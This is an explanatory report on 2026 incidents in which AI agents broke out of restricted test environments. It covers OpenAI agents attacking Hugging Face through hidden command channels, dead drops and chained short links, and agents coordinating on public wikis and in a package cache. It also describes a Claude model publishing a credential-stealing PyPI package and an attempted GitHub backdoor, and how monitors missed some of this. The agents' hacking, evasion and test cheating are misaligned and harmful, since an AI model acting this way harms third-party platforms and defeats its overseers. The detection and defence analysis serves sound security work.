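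A follow-up, *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, describes a more secure version of the same process. Like the first, it checked for commands every seven seconds, but it could run for up to six hours and ran only commands with a valid digital signature. Without that check, anyone else who managed to change the public command file could have given the machine orders. The process encrypted its output so that only the holder of a private key could read it. It did not require the commands to be encrypted, so anyone who found the command file could decode and read it.

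This version used a staff member's stolen token to save its output to a dataset under Hugging Face's own "huggingchat" account. As with the Shai-Hulud worms, checking the account's reputation would not have helped. The files looked less normal. Each was named with the machine's name and a running number, and they accumulated on a separate branch (a parallel version of the dataset), where casual visitors would not see them.

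The same analysis found an earlier script that replaced an access token in its own output with the word "REDACTED" before saving the output to a public dataset. This was probably meant to keep the token working, since many platforms search public files for tokens and cancel the ones they find. Yet the agents gave several of their scripts filenames ending in "_c2". A search for that ending would have found them, but presumably also scripts by security students and researchers.

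Timestamps suggest that the scripts added more protection to their data as the agents gained access, moving from plain text to split and compressed data and then to signatures and encryption. This progression is less certain than how the channels worked. The recovered program puts a different prefix on its encrypted messages than the one found in the dataset, so it was not the exact version that produced that data. The accounts also fell into two families, which could mean two phases of one effort or two groups of agents working separately.

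### Why closing one channel did not stop the traffic

The agents' main channel was a request-capture service, where they used more than 100 addresses once each. They kept second-stage loaders, the short programs that fetch the rest of a toolkit, on paste sites and on file drops, where anyone can leave a file for someone else to download. They used Hugging Face datasets as dead drops, with compressed data in the commits and branches. When the agents could not get traffic out of Hugging Face directly, they sent it through a Space (a small application hosted on the platform) that forwarded anyone's web requests.

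The request-capture service could not have solved the problem by closing addresses after each report, because the agents would already have abandoned them. Closing the whole service would not have been enough either, since the labels were inside the message and the agents could move it to another service unchanged. The same format worked in a dataset commit and in text the agents sent out inside an error message. In its first statement, Hugging Face called this "self-migrating" command and control.

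The machines changed as well. Each new sandbox started with a fresh identity and a random name, then downloaded its tools again and reconnected to the existing channels. Hatagale points out that this doesn't fit the usual idea of persistence, in which an attacker installs something that survives a restart. The agents could lose a machine and continue, because the next one would fetch the same loader from the same paste.

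That loader was also a weak point because many new machines needed the same paste, while almost everything else in the campaign changed. Removing the paste would at least have forced the agents to post another copy and tell the new machines where to find it. The message format also stayed the same. A platform that knew how the four labels were arranged could have searched for them in uploads from any account, much as analysts found BlueDelta's repositories by searching for a repeated name. Encryption would have defeated some of these searches, but the agents did not encrypt everything.

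Hugging Face ended the intrusion by acting at the ends of the channels. It shut down the dataset feature that the agents had used to run commands, cut off internal network access and got the launchpad closed with the provider's cooperation. The last recorded action came shortly afterwards, on 13 July. A paste site controls neither end, so it can only remove its own part of the channel and tell someone who does control one.

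### The record Hugging Face reconstructed

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, which it sorted into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. (These clusters have nothing to do with the clusters of machines.) The first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. noze gives the count for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and building the command channel |
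| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in, including searches about the agents' own environment |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over internal machines and spreading through the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and in source code systems |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Exfiltration, keeping access and cleaning up |

The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds over the whole period, and one every 11 seconds on 11 July. Those rates are high for one person at a keyboard, but a busy build system would easily exceed them.

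The agents spent much of the first day building the channels, before they had entered Hugging Face. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's estimate that the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half of the four and a half days. The public services therefore had traces of the operation about two days before Hugging Face did.

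Only 56 of the actions, or about 0.3%, were exfiltration. Someone who read 100 random actions from the log would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing any. The count of 56 probably leaves out the routine return of command output, which also carried data out of Hugging Face, so the share of actions in which information left the company was probably higher. Most of the other actions made no progress. The agents tried an approach, failed, switched channels if something had blocked them, and later came back to earlier leads.

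Hatagale argues that this volume defeats any control that judges one action at a time. An intruder who can fail thousands of times needs only a few actions to get past the control, and the failures make those few hard to find. The argument is convincing for a control that blocks actions without recording them. But a control that counts failures could use the same volume as evidence, because a normal user doesn't keep trying after several thousand refusals.

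Because the agents encoded their data, an ordinary text search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they stole. For larger stored files, they split the data, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. Hugging Face could read the rest of the secrets once it had worked out the key, which the agents had used throughout the campaign and leaked in scattered parts of the logs. The company did this with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines, because the commercial models it tried first had safety filters that blocked the work.

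Hatagale also suggests that a company replay the timeline's actions through its own detectors, record the number of the action that triggers the first alarm, and check that the same detectors raise no alarms during an ordinary day's work. By the daily counts, an alarm at action 5,000 would have come near the start of the activity on 11 July, and one at action 12,000 near the end of it. This measure of delay doesn't depend on how fast an agent works. But a detector could score well because it happens to suit this one intrusion, so a good score would be weak evidence that it can detect agents that behave differently.

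Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed the intrusion itself, with much of the evidence coming from logs that the agents left on the launchpad. It could count only the actions it recovered, so the true number may be higher. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later studied about 1,300 transcripts from the agents. Their study provides independent evidence of what the agents were doing, but that evidence comes from OpenAI's side and is not an outside examination of Hugging Face's systems.

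### What HiddenLayer found in two repositories

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes the same campaign from the outside. The company's monitoring came across the two dead-drop repositories during the attack, and its tools automatically listed their contents and history. The list had 544 objects according to this account, and HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them, but the page for the company's technical paper gives a total of 547. Hugging Face had also sent every file in the repositories to VirusTotal for malware scanning, and researchers who subscribe to that service can still get copies.

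The uploads spanned 8 hours and 36 minutes, from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning. During that time, the agents gained full control of a host machine by three routes and started using four command-and-control programs. The repositories held the source code of these tools, command output and stolen files.

Some of the stolen files contained live credentials. One was a temporary Amazon cloud credential, issued at 18:01, that appeared in a repository two to three hours later. It was valid until 00:13, so anyone who found it could have used it for at least three hours. Another was a database credential with no expiry date, which would work until somebody changed it. HiddenLayer reported all of this to the affected company. Valid credentials in public files are among the easier things for a platform to find, because many follow a known pattern and their issuers can check whether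 they work, and searching for them here would have led the platform to a dead drop.

The agents also repeated work. They wrote code for the same cluster login method at least three times instead of reusing it. One agent ran an exploit against six copies of the same program within six minutes and got an identical result each time. Others guessed filenames one after another when a single directory listing would have shown them all. Four processes serving different dead drops ran on one machine at the same time. When an agent tried to clean up, it stopped its own process and left the duplicates running.

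HiddenLayer could not tell from the files alone whether the duplication came from limited memory, sandboxes that reset between runs, many copies of the model working in parallel, or something else. METR later found that about 700 agents took part, which makes parallel work the most natural explanation for much of the duplication, though the other causes may have contributed. Whatever the cause, platforms can look for several tools with the same function but different code uploaded to related accounts within hours, because one developer would be unlikely to produce them.

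Encryption was just as uneven. The agents consistently encrypted stolen secrets and search results, with a scheme that they rewrote in four generations of tools. But on the same channels they sent status messages that were only compressed and had command labels in plain language. Most of the machine and system names in HiddenLayer's report come from those messages. A later generation of the tools encrypted the status messages too. The agents may have been becoming more careful, or that version may just never have included an unencrypted status channel.

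HiddenLayer warns against judging an attacker's ability from a sample of its tools, because the quality of the agents' code varied so much. On the same day, the agents produced sound encryption and an eight-line password stealer with almost no error handling. The files also didn't make the agents' motive clear. One set came from an earlier AI agent's security evaluation and included that agent's private notes and session transcript, which fits the aim of cheating on a test. But the tools could also list everything in a cloud account and search stored copies of hard drives, and HiddenLayer found nothing in them to distinguish these agents from an intruder with much wider aims. A platform that had found the repositories in July could have established that they were dangerous without learning their purpose.

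The window covers about 8% of the campaign's duration and includes only the traffic that passed through two repositories. It doesn't include the first break-in. HiddenLayer is confident about where the files came from because it collected them itself, but it acknowledges that examining them can't independently prove their origin.

### Nearly a million short links

A link shortener stores a long web address and returns a short one that redirects to it. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026, describes how the agents used one to store programs. At first their internet access let them load pages but not submit forms or send data in the usual way. They worked around this restriction with a series of online services, mainly the shortener, on which they created almost a million links.

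Each link led to a page that showed a fragment of encoded text and the identifier of the next link. Anyone who followed the chain from the first link and joined the fragments would get a complete program. A single fragment was too small to mean much and looked like any other encoded data.

The investigation began with three members of Parse, a startup with no connection to Hugging Face. On 11 September, they learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They suspected that the agents had reached it through URL scanners, services that open a web address on their own machines and report what they find. While searching these services, they found a scan of a dozen links from one URL shortener. The links formed a chain that decoded to a tool for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain contained a reference to OpenAI's internal package server.

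Using that pattern, the team and five collaborators checked millions of addresses to collect the shortener's links from the period of the attack. Over two weeks they wrote programs to follow the chains and decoded more than 80,000 payloads. They collected roughly a dozen links for each decoded payload, in line with the first chain they found, although some of the links belong to material they have not decoded.

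Decoding the chains was the hard part because the agents had used hundreds of different formats. Some were plain base64, and others were several layers of encoding and compression around an encrypted file. The keys to the encrypted files were only in other chains, so even someone who studied one such chain thoroughly could not have read it without collecting the others.

Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched what it had found in its own investigation and considered them duplicates. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but not about these links, which were still online more than two months after the attack. The 80,000 payloads can't be compared directly with the 17,600 actions Hugging Face counted, because a payload is a piece of text that an agent prepared, possibly several times and perhaps without ever running it. The larger number therefore doesn't show that Hugging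 Face missed most of the intrusion.

The published dataset leaves out credentials, personal data, details of Hugging Face's systems, the shorteners' names and everything the team had not decoded. Other researchers can check the team's reading of the payloads, but they can't easily repeat the collection or estimate how much is missing.

Swarm traces adds to the channels that Hugging Face listed. The agents moved data out through DNS requests, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. They also uploaded software images to Docker Hub, a public registry for ready-to-run programs, and tried to delete some of the evidence.

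URL scanners held more links than the first dozen. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans on one such service, dating from November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from AI agents. The agents used the scanner to get around limits on their internet access, and the scanner published a record of each visit. The researchers link at least some of the scans to the OpenAI agents but have only moderate confidence in part of the evidence, so the 30,000 figure is best treated as a count of possible cases.

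### Attempts to pass sign-up tests

Many platforms ask new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Swarm traces found that the agents tried to build CAPTCHA solvers to register accounts, but these attempts don't show that any solver worked. In a separate case, an AI agent failed a CAPTCHA, according to an Anthropic report covered by Capelouto (2026) in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*. One failure is not enough to show that the tests are reliable, especially when models improve from month to month.

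The agents had accounts on Hugging Face. Kane found two, "newpc360" and "newpcQQ", and the follow-up analysis found three more, each named "user-" followed by eight random letters. Neither source establishes how the agents got the accounts. Names like these are a weak sign on their own, since people who don't care about their username choose similar ones. An investigation is much easier to justify when a group of accounts with such names upload datasets with the same odd settings.

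A sign-up test can only stop an agent that needs to sign up. The effort these agents put into solvers suggests that the tests were at least an obstacle, but when a test blocked them, they could use other services without signing up. They created links on a shortener just by loading pages, and they wrote to an official Hugging Face dataset with a token stolen from a staff member.

### What each service could have seen

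Most of the services involved have not published their logs, so some of the following is inferred from how the services work and from the programs researchers recovered.

| Service | Traces it could have seen alone |
|---|---|
| Request-capture service | More than 100 addresses that each served one purpose and then fell silent; compressed data arriving from machines at one company, with machine names in the address |
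| Paste sites and file drops | An encoded loader that newly started machines kept downloading |
| Hugging Face, as a host of datasets | Programs hidden in dataset settings; one of its own machines reading the same file every seven seconds; compressed data on side branches; a staff token writing files named after machines |
| Link shortener | Nearly a million links that led to fragments of text; if the agents made them all during the five days, about two new links a second |
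| URL scanner | Pages with nothing on them except encoded text and the identifier of another link |
| Code-testing service | Submitted programs that opened network connections and downloaded tools when their job was to run a test |

Several of these traces would have justified a closer look. The link shortener's was the strongest, because an ordinary customer is unlikely to need a million links to fragments of base64. The paste sites had the least evidence, since a short encoded text with many readers could be a popular configuration file.

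Other traces appeared only when someone compared services:

- **A command and its reply.** In the program that Kane recovered, the command was in a Hugging Face dataset and the output went to webhook.site. Hugging Face could see a file being read, and webhook.site could see data arriving. The fingerprint in the reply matches the command file, but a person needs both to notice.
- **A move from one channel to another.** When an address stopped receiving messages, its operator could reasonably have concluded that the activity was over. Someone who was also watching a paste site or a dataset might have seen messages in the same format start to arrive there.
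- **The contents of encrypted files.** The keys were often somewhere other than the files they opened. Hugging Face found its key by searching across its logs, and the Swarm traces team found others only after it had collected many separate chains.
- **The size of the operation.** Each service saw a few accounts or a batch of anonymous requests. It took the agents' own messages and transcripts, which OpenAI held, to show that about 700 agents were working on the same attack.
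- **The victim.** Nothing about a short link connected it to Hugging Face until someone followed a whole chain through a URL scanner's records and decoded the result. Hugging Face's own monitoring had combined signals from several internal systems into an alert during the attack, although the alert did not page the staff on call, but it had no view of the shortener, where the links stayed online until September.

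## Agents using open wikis and text-sharing sites as message boards

In May and June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another on a nearly abandoned German wiki. Their task was to look up public statistics. OpenAI let them read the web but tried to stop them from posting. They still made about 17,000 edits, because the wiki's software accepts edits through the same kind of request that a browser uses to load a page.

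The researchers who found the edits think these agents were probably separate from the group that broke into Hugging Face. According to TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*, the wiki agents had internet access by design and never mentioned the package server where the other group kept its message board.

### How reading a page can change it

Browsers mostly send GET requests, which fetch a page from a server, and POST requests, which send the server something to store, such as a completed form. On almost every website, a filter that passes only GET requests therefore allows reading and blocks writing. But the distinction is only a convention, and each site's software determines what a request does.

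DSEWiki, a volunteer-edited site for German-speaking programmers, runs on a variant of UseModWiki, a program from the early 2000s. A person edits a page by filling in a form, but an agent could make the same edit by requesting a web address that contained the instruction to edit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, traces this weakness to the component that reads incoming requests, which combines details from web addresses and submitted forms, and the wiki treats them alike. TNW examined the source code and found no check on how a request arrived.

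A site without this flaw can still carry messages. A commenter on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the post on the forum LessWrong that presented the findings, gives the example of a server that publishes its access log. Every visit adds a line to the log, so a visitor who can only read pages still leaves text for others to see.

### DSEWiki from May to July 2026

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the activity in late August with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They published their report and data on 4 September.

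News stories give different totals, partly because they count different things. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers counted about 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined, including roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DSEWiki. The "more than 15,000" in the first Reuters story is a less precise figure for DSEWiki alone.

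The agents began on 11 May with test edits, mostly the word "test", on practice pages that wikis provide for newcomers. On 24 May they reached DSEWiki and started posting lists of links. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

A message board was useful to the agents because their task was timed. TNW describes five rounds of questions in which agents had to find a figure for the next state or country in a randomly ordered list. They had fifteen minutes for the first round and as little as sixty seconds for later ones. Many agents were working through the same list in the same order at different speeds, so those ahead could post answers for those behind. In one case, an agent posted a figure of 20,369 for Nevada, and another agent that received the question twenty minutes later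 answered it immediately.

A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up. The volume jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. At that rate, the wiki received about as many edits every 15 minutes as it had in the previous ten years.

The moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The moderator also had to restore the front page nine times. On 19 June one agent noticed that pages were being deleted in alphabetical order. It posted a warning with the time of its observation and gave a backup page a name beginning with "ZZZ" so that it would be among the last deleted. Other agents copied the idea.

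The agents stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst of edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July. The moderator spent five more weeks cleaning up after the June activity. The agents had also looked for security flaws in the wiki, apparently without success, and registered an account that imitated an administrator's name by swapping in a lookalike letter. They shared ways around the limits on their internet access.

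Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts carried about 3,700 different names that the agents had chosen. That is about five posts per name. The number of agents could be higher or lower, since an agent could use several names and two agents could choose the same one. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

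The names alone would have been poor evidence, because anyone can type "OpenAI" into a name field. The IP addresses were somewhat better evidence. About 98.5% of the suspected DSEWiki edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The agents sent 197 edits through other cloud providers and the anonymity network Tor, which would account for most of the remaining 1.5%. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. The researchers had only the posts and not the agents' private reasoning, so some of their account of what the agents did is educated guesswork.

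Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain how so many agents ended up on the same wiki. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that each agent searched for sites it could edit by requesting a page, and that DSEWiki came up early. Willison suggests that the agents were still being trained, and that the training may have taught later ones where to look. The first explanation has some support, because a different company's model named the wiki software, UseModWiki, when the researchers simply asked it. But many sites run UseModWiki, so that result doesn't explain why the agents settled on this one.

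### OpenAI's response

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. In a statement on X, the company called it an instance of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents and promised to publish a framework in the coming weeks.

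OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, published on 26 August, does not mention the wiki. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to the intrusion and would not have belonged in the report. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

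OpenAI may have known earlier, because internet addresses linked to the company first appeared in the wiki's logs on 21 June, a day before the agents stopped. The researchers infer that employees found the activity and shut it down. The timing makes that likely, but the logs don't record how much those visitors understood or whom they told.

Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but did not say when the report arrived. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two days.

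### The sites that turned up within days

Other people began finding more sites within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and reused phrases. A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers soon listed at least 14 websites.

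Investigators counted different numbers of sites. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Reuters, 9 September). Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI identified 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group listed 23 that it considered credible. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone the reporters interviewed agreed that the total was above ten. Most investigators named the same core of wikis, text-storage sites and two link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto.

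Many of the cases found were small. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Such sites often don't require an account, which makes them convenient for both these agents and malware authors.

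Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that Vanderbilt's public statistics page worked as a published log of the kind the LessWrong commenter described. Agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and the page publicly recorded the database queries they had put in those requests, along with one user's access key. DeGraff also found that agents had searched the web for exposed access keys, including one on an obscure GitHub page, and used them to fetch public crime figures from an FBI site. Keys leaked on a code host can therefore attract agents that are not trying to attack anyone.

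Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* reports about 1,000 more messages, none of which were stored on any site. The agents used echo services, which are developer testing tools that return whatever text a visitor puts into the web address. The link contains the whole message in encoded form, and the service decodes it for anyone who opens the link. Most of these messages had the same kinds of targets and labels as the wiki posts, so Zenity Labs attributes them to the same group. It says a few dozen were bare tests that nobody could attribute.

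In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported the results of a later search (Greig, 2026). It said that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia, and that agents probably run by OpenAI had kept notes about their tasks in Etherpad, a public notepad the foundation hosts. It found no sign that agents had used the edits or notes to coordinate.

The researchers do not think the list of sites is complete. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters. Zenity Labs found the encoded links in commercial indexes that record which web pages link to which. A link normally enters such an index only when a page contains it, but nobody has found the pages that contained these links. Zenity Labs suspects they are more message boards.

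Axios cautions that outsiders have not confirmed much of the material or traced most of the new sites to any company. Some of the smaller finds may be ordinary spam or somebody else's agents.

### A message board in a package cache

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had built their own message board inside OpenAI, on a server running Artifactory, a package repository that organisations run for their own machines. Artifactory caches packages so that machines don't have to fetch them from the public registry every time.

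*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, 2026) explains how the board worked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the security test, each meant to be isolated from the rest. Some, usually those whose task was impossible because of a mistake in the test, started examining Artifactory for a way to cheat. They noticed that the cache showed which packages other agents were fetching. Artifactory doesn't separate its users' activity, so the agents could see what others were doing before any of them tried to communicate.

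One agent then began leaving messages by creating directories in the cache, which required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The messages did not look like package names. Wijk and colleagues reproduce a request that begins with "zzASK", followed by the recipient's name, the sender's name and a long question in capital letters, with underscores in place of spaces. Many of the agents named themselves after their tasks. Some of these habits resemble those on DSEWiki, where agents also chose their own names and began page titles with a run of Zs. Investigators should be careful about inferring a link from these resemblances, because the two groups were probably separate and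 models from one developer may well come up with similar names without any contact.

The main lesson for registries is that permission to install can include permission to write. An operator probably thinks of an install-only account as read-only, but each new package a machine requests through it can change a cache that other machines can see. Public registries such as PyPI require an account to publish, so this method would not work on them unchanged. It is more likely to be used on shared caches, because companies, universities and test laboratories put them between their machines and the public registries.

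An operator could look for directories that match no published package, names far longer than any real package's, or many machines reading an entry that none of them installs. If an operator checks for these signs, tens of thousands of such entries in five days should be easy to find on a server meant only for installing packages.

This board was on a private server, so outsiders could not have found it by searching the web. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR's investigators were missing a small fraction of what the agents exchanged. The agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one and also communicated in other ways.

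### How outside researchers search for message boards

Von Arx and colleagues found DSEWiki without a tip. After the Hugging Face intrusion, they asked what an agent with restricted internet access would look for, and searched the places where it would look. The following procedure combines their method with later investigators' variations.

1. **List the services that a visitor can write to by page request.** The researchers wanted services that are easy to reach from a command line and have no sign-up and no bot filter. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for every category of software that fits, and it suggested forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, among other things. A script then probed each category further. When the researchers asked for specific programs, UseModWiki was second on the list of wikis. They used Kimi so that the questions would not trigger another model's safety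 filters.
2. **Look for sudden activity on dormant pages.** Many wikis publish a list of recent changes. On a site that has had two edits a year, a few dozen in one afternoon are obvious, whatever they say.
3. **Check the names, addresses and repeated phrases.** The investigators whom Reuters interviewed looked for identical strings of data on different sites at about the same time, for the same or similar usernames, and for answers to the same obscure questions. Some also traced internet addresses to Azure.
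4. **Search again with whatever turns up.** Wiedermann-Möller searched for names and phrases from the wiki. Zenity Labs noticed an echo service in the wiki data, guessed that agents might have stored messages in its links, and searched the link indexes for sites that the agents were known to have visited.

The first step, asking a language model to name writable sites, works because models tend to give similar answers, so the list is likely to include the sites an agent would try. It will miss unusual sites that an agent finds by trial and error.

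The last two steps are good at finding more of a group that somebody has already found, but much worse at finding a new group, which would have different tasks and possibly different habits. The list of 20-odd sites is therefore good evidence of how widely one group of agents spread, but provides little evidence of how many groups there were. Moderators also remove evidence as they clean up their sites, which is why one commenter on the LessWrong post proposes regular sweeps instead of a single search.

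### What could have alerted a site with one moderator

DSEWiki's moderator noticed the agents nine days after they arrived, and no automated system detected them. A simple alarm that emailed the moderator whenever the wiki received ten edits in a day would have done better. In the previous decade, it would have given a false alarm only if half of the decade's edits had fallen on one day. It would probably have gone off in May, because about 4,000 of the agents' edits fell outside their busiest week, and certainly on 16 June or soon after.

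An earlier warning would have helped, because a moderator who learned of the problem in the first few days would have had only a few lists of links to deal with. Once the agents were creating 400 pages a day, moderators could not delete them fast enough.

The HTTP request method would have been another good sign. UseModWiki handles GET and POST requests the same way, but an ordinary web server log records which one was used. A person who edits through the wiki's own form would normally send a POST request, so an edit saved by GET is odd even if it is the only one that day. This check could therefore work on a wiki too busy for a simple count, though an old script might occasionally cause a false alarm.

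Someone who hosts several wikis could notice the same link or phrase appearing on unrelated ones in one afternoon, when each moderator would see only some spam on their own wiki. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, including DSEWiki. He told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

These checks depend on the agents being conspicuous, and a search for names depends on the agents choosing recognisable ones. About half of the DSEWiki accounts did not mention OpenAI. Zenity Labs found 1,000 messages whose labels matched none of the names from the wiki, because most labels described a single message instead of its author. A search for the 3,700 known names would have missed all of these messages, and a search for known phrases would also have missed them until someone decoded the links.

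Quiet agents on a busy site are even harder to detect. The operator of a paste site can't look for activity on dormant pages, because every paste is new, and a hundred short messages about Iowa would be lost among the ordinary uploads. The most useful remaining clue is probably the content, such as many visitors posting answers to the same obscure question within a few minutes. But a popular homework assignment could produce the same pattern, and the operator would have to know the question before searching for it. Even the Wikimedia Foundation, which has its own security staff, expressed concern about how much effort it took to find what the agents had done on its sites.

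## Agents publishing malicious packages, models and code changes

The agents on the wikis left text for one another to read, but in three other cases from 2026, agents published code for other people's machines to run. One put a package on PyPI, one proposed a change to a project on GitHub, and one uploaded models to Hugging Face. The first two were taking security tests and targeted real systems unrelated to the tests. The third was working for an unidentified attacker.

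### A package on PyPI

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice target to find a hidden piece of text. The target was a fictional company. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the model was running without the filters that normally block hacking.

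In a September 2026 assessment of this and three similar incidents, Anthropic numbers the model's actions from 1 to 1,881. The model reached the internet at about action 30, with credentials it had found inside the exercise. It had also read in a document that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain Python package. PyPI had no package of that name. By action 69 the model had decided to register the name, publish credential-collecting code under it, and wait for the user to install it.

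Earlier, at action 58, the model had identified other public services where anyone can write, such as Pastebin, as a possible bridge between the machine it controlled and the fictional employee's. The dead drops in the Hugging Face intrusion relied on the same idea, which this model came up with while working alone.

Publishing the package was much harder than planning it. A PyPI account needs an email address, and the model spent roughly actions 85 to 300 trying one email provider after another. It then looked for a phone number to register an address with, and for money to pay for the number. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free, disposable email service whose domain PyPI had not blocked, and published the package at around action 1,400. About 70% of the run came between the decision and the upload. PyPI's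 sign-up rules delayed the model, but a blocklist of email domains fails once someone finds a domain that isn't on it, and an agent can keep looking for a long time.

The model published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, whose scanners install new packages in isolation to see what they do. PyPI removed the package within an hour. One of the scanning companies probably reported it, since their systems are built to find such packages.

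One scanner leaked its own credentials while installing the package. The model used them to get into the security company's live database, which is the most serious harm that Anthropic reports from this case. The only known victim was a company checking the package for malware, and no ordinary developer is known to have installed it. A registry that estimated the damage from the number of installations would have been wrong on both points.

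The removal did not end the attempt. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

Anthropic learned of this only later, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search about 141,000 test transcripts. It announced its findings on 30 July. PyPI had presumably handled the package like any other, without knowing that an AI model had published it.

### Whether the model knew that PyPI was real

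In July, Anthropic described the incident as closer to an operational failure, because the model had kept calling its surroundings a simulation. In September, it revised this view and concluded that the model had read the evidence with a bias towards continuing, and that its conduct was reckless.

For the main evidence, Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had no information about the exercise. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled what it saw as real in only three places, or about 1% of its actions. One of these was PyPI's defence against bots, which the model wrote at action 81 "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it concluded that it was fairly confident of being in a simulation after all. It also treated the security scanners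 as scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic also altered the evidence and reran the model from points shortly before it committed to the upload. Realistic details, such as genuine-looking certificate information, made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. But when one line in the results said that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

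This suggests that a registry could easily add a notice to its sign-up and upload responses stating that it is a live public service and that test agents must stop. The notice would be more direct than a bot check, which is only indirect evidence that a site is real and which the model explained away. Nobody has tried this on a real platform, and the evidence comes from replays of one model's run. The effect might also wear off. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three more model turns followed. An agent sent by an attacker would probably ignore the notice.

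Anthropic tested a new set of automated monitors that read transcripts after the fact. They would have missed this incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. A separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. PyPI had no access to the reasoning and removed the credential-stealing package within the hour. An agent's stated reasoning is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether an upload is dangerous.

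Newer models do better but are still not safe. In a simulated exercise modelled on this one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack and the usual filters are on.

### A backdoor offered to a GitHub project

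The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5 between 25 and 28 July. One important difference, as Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is that AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it also had the developers' safety filters switched off.

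AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of that attempt from AISI's technical paper.

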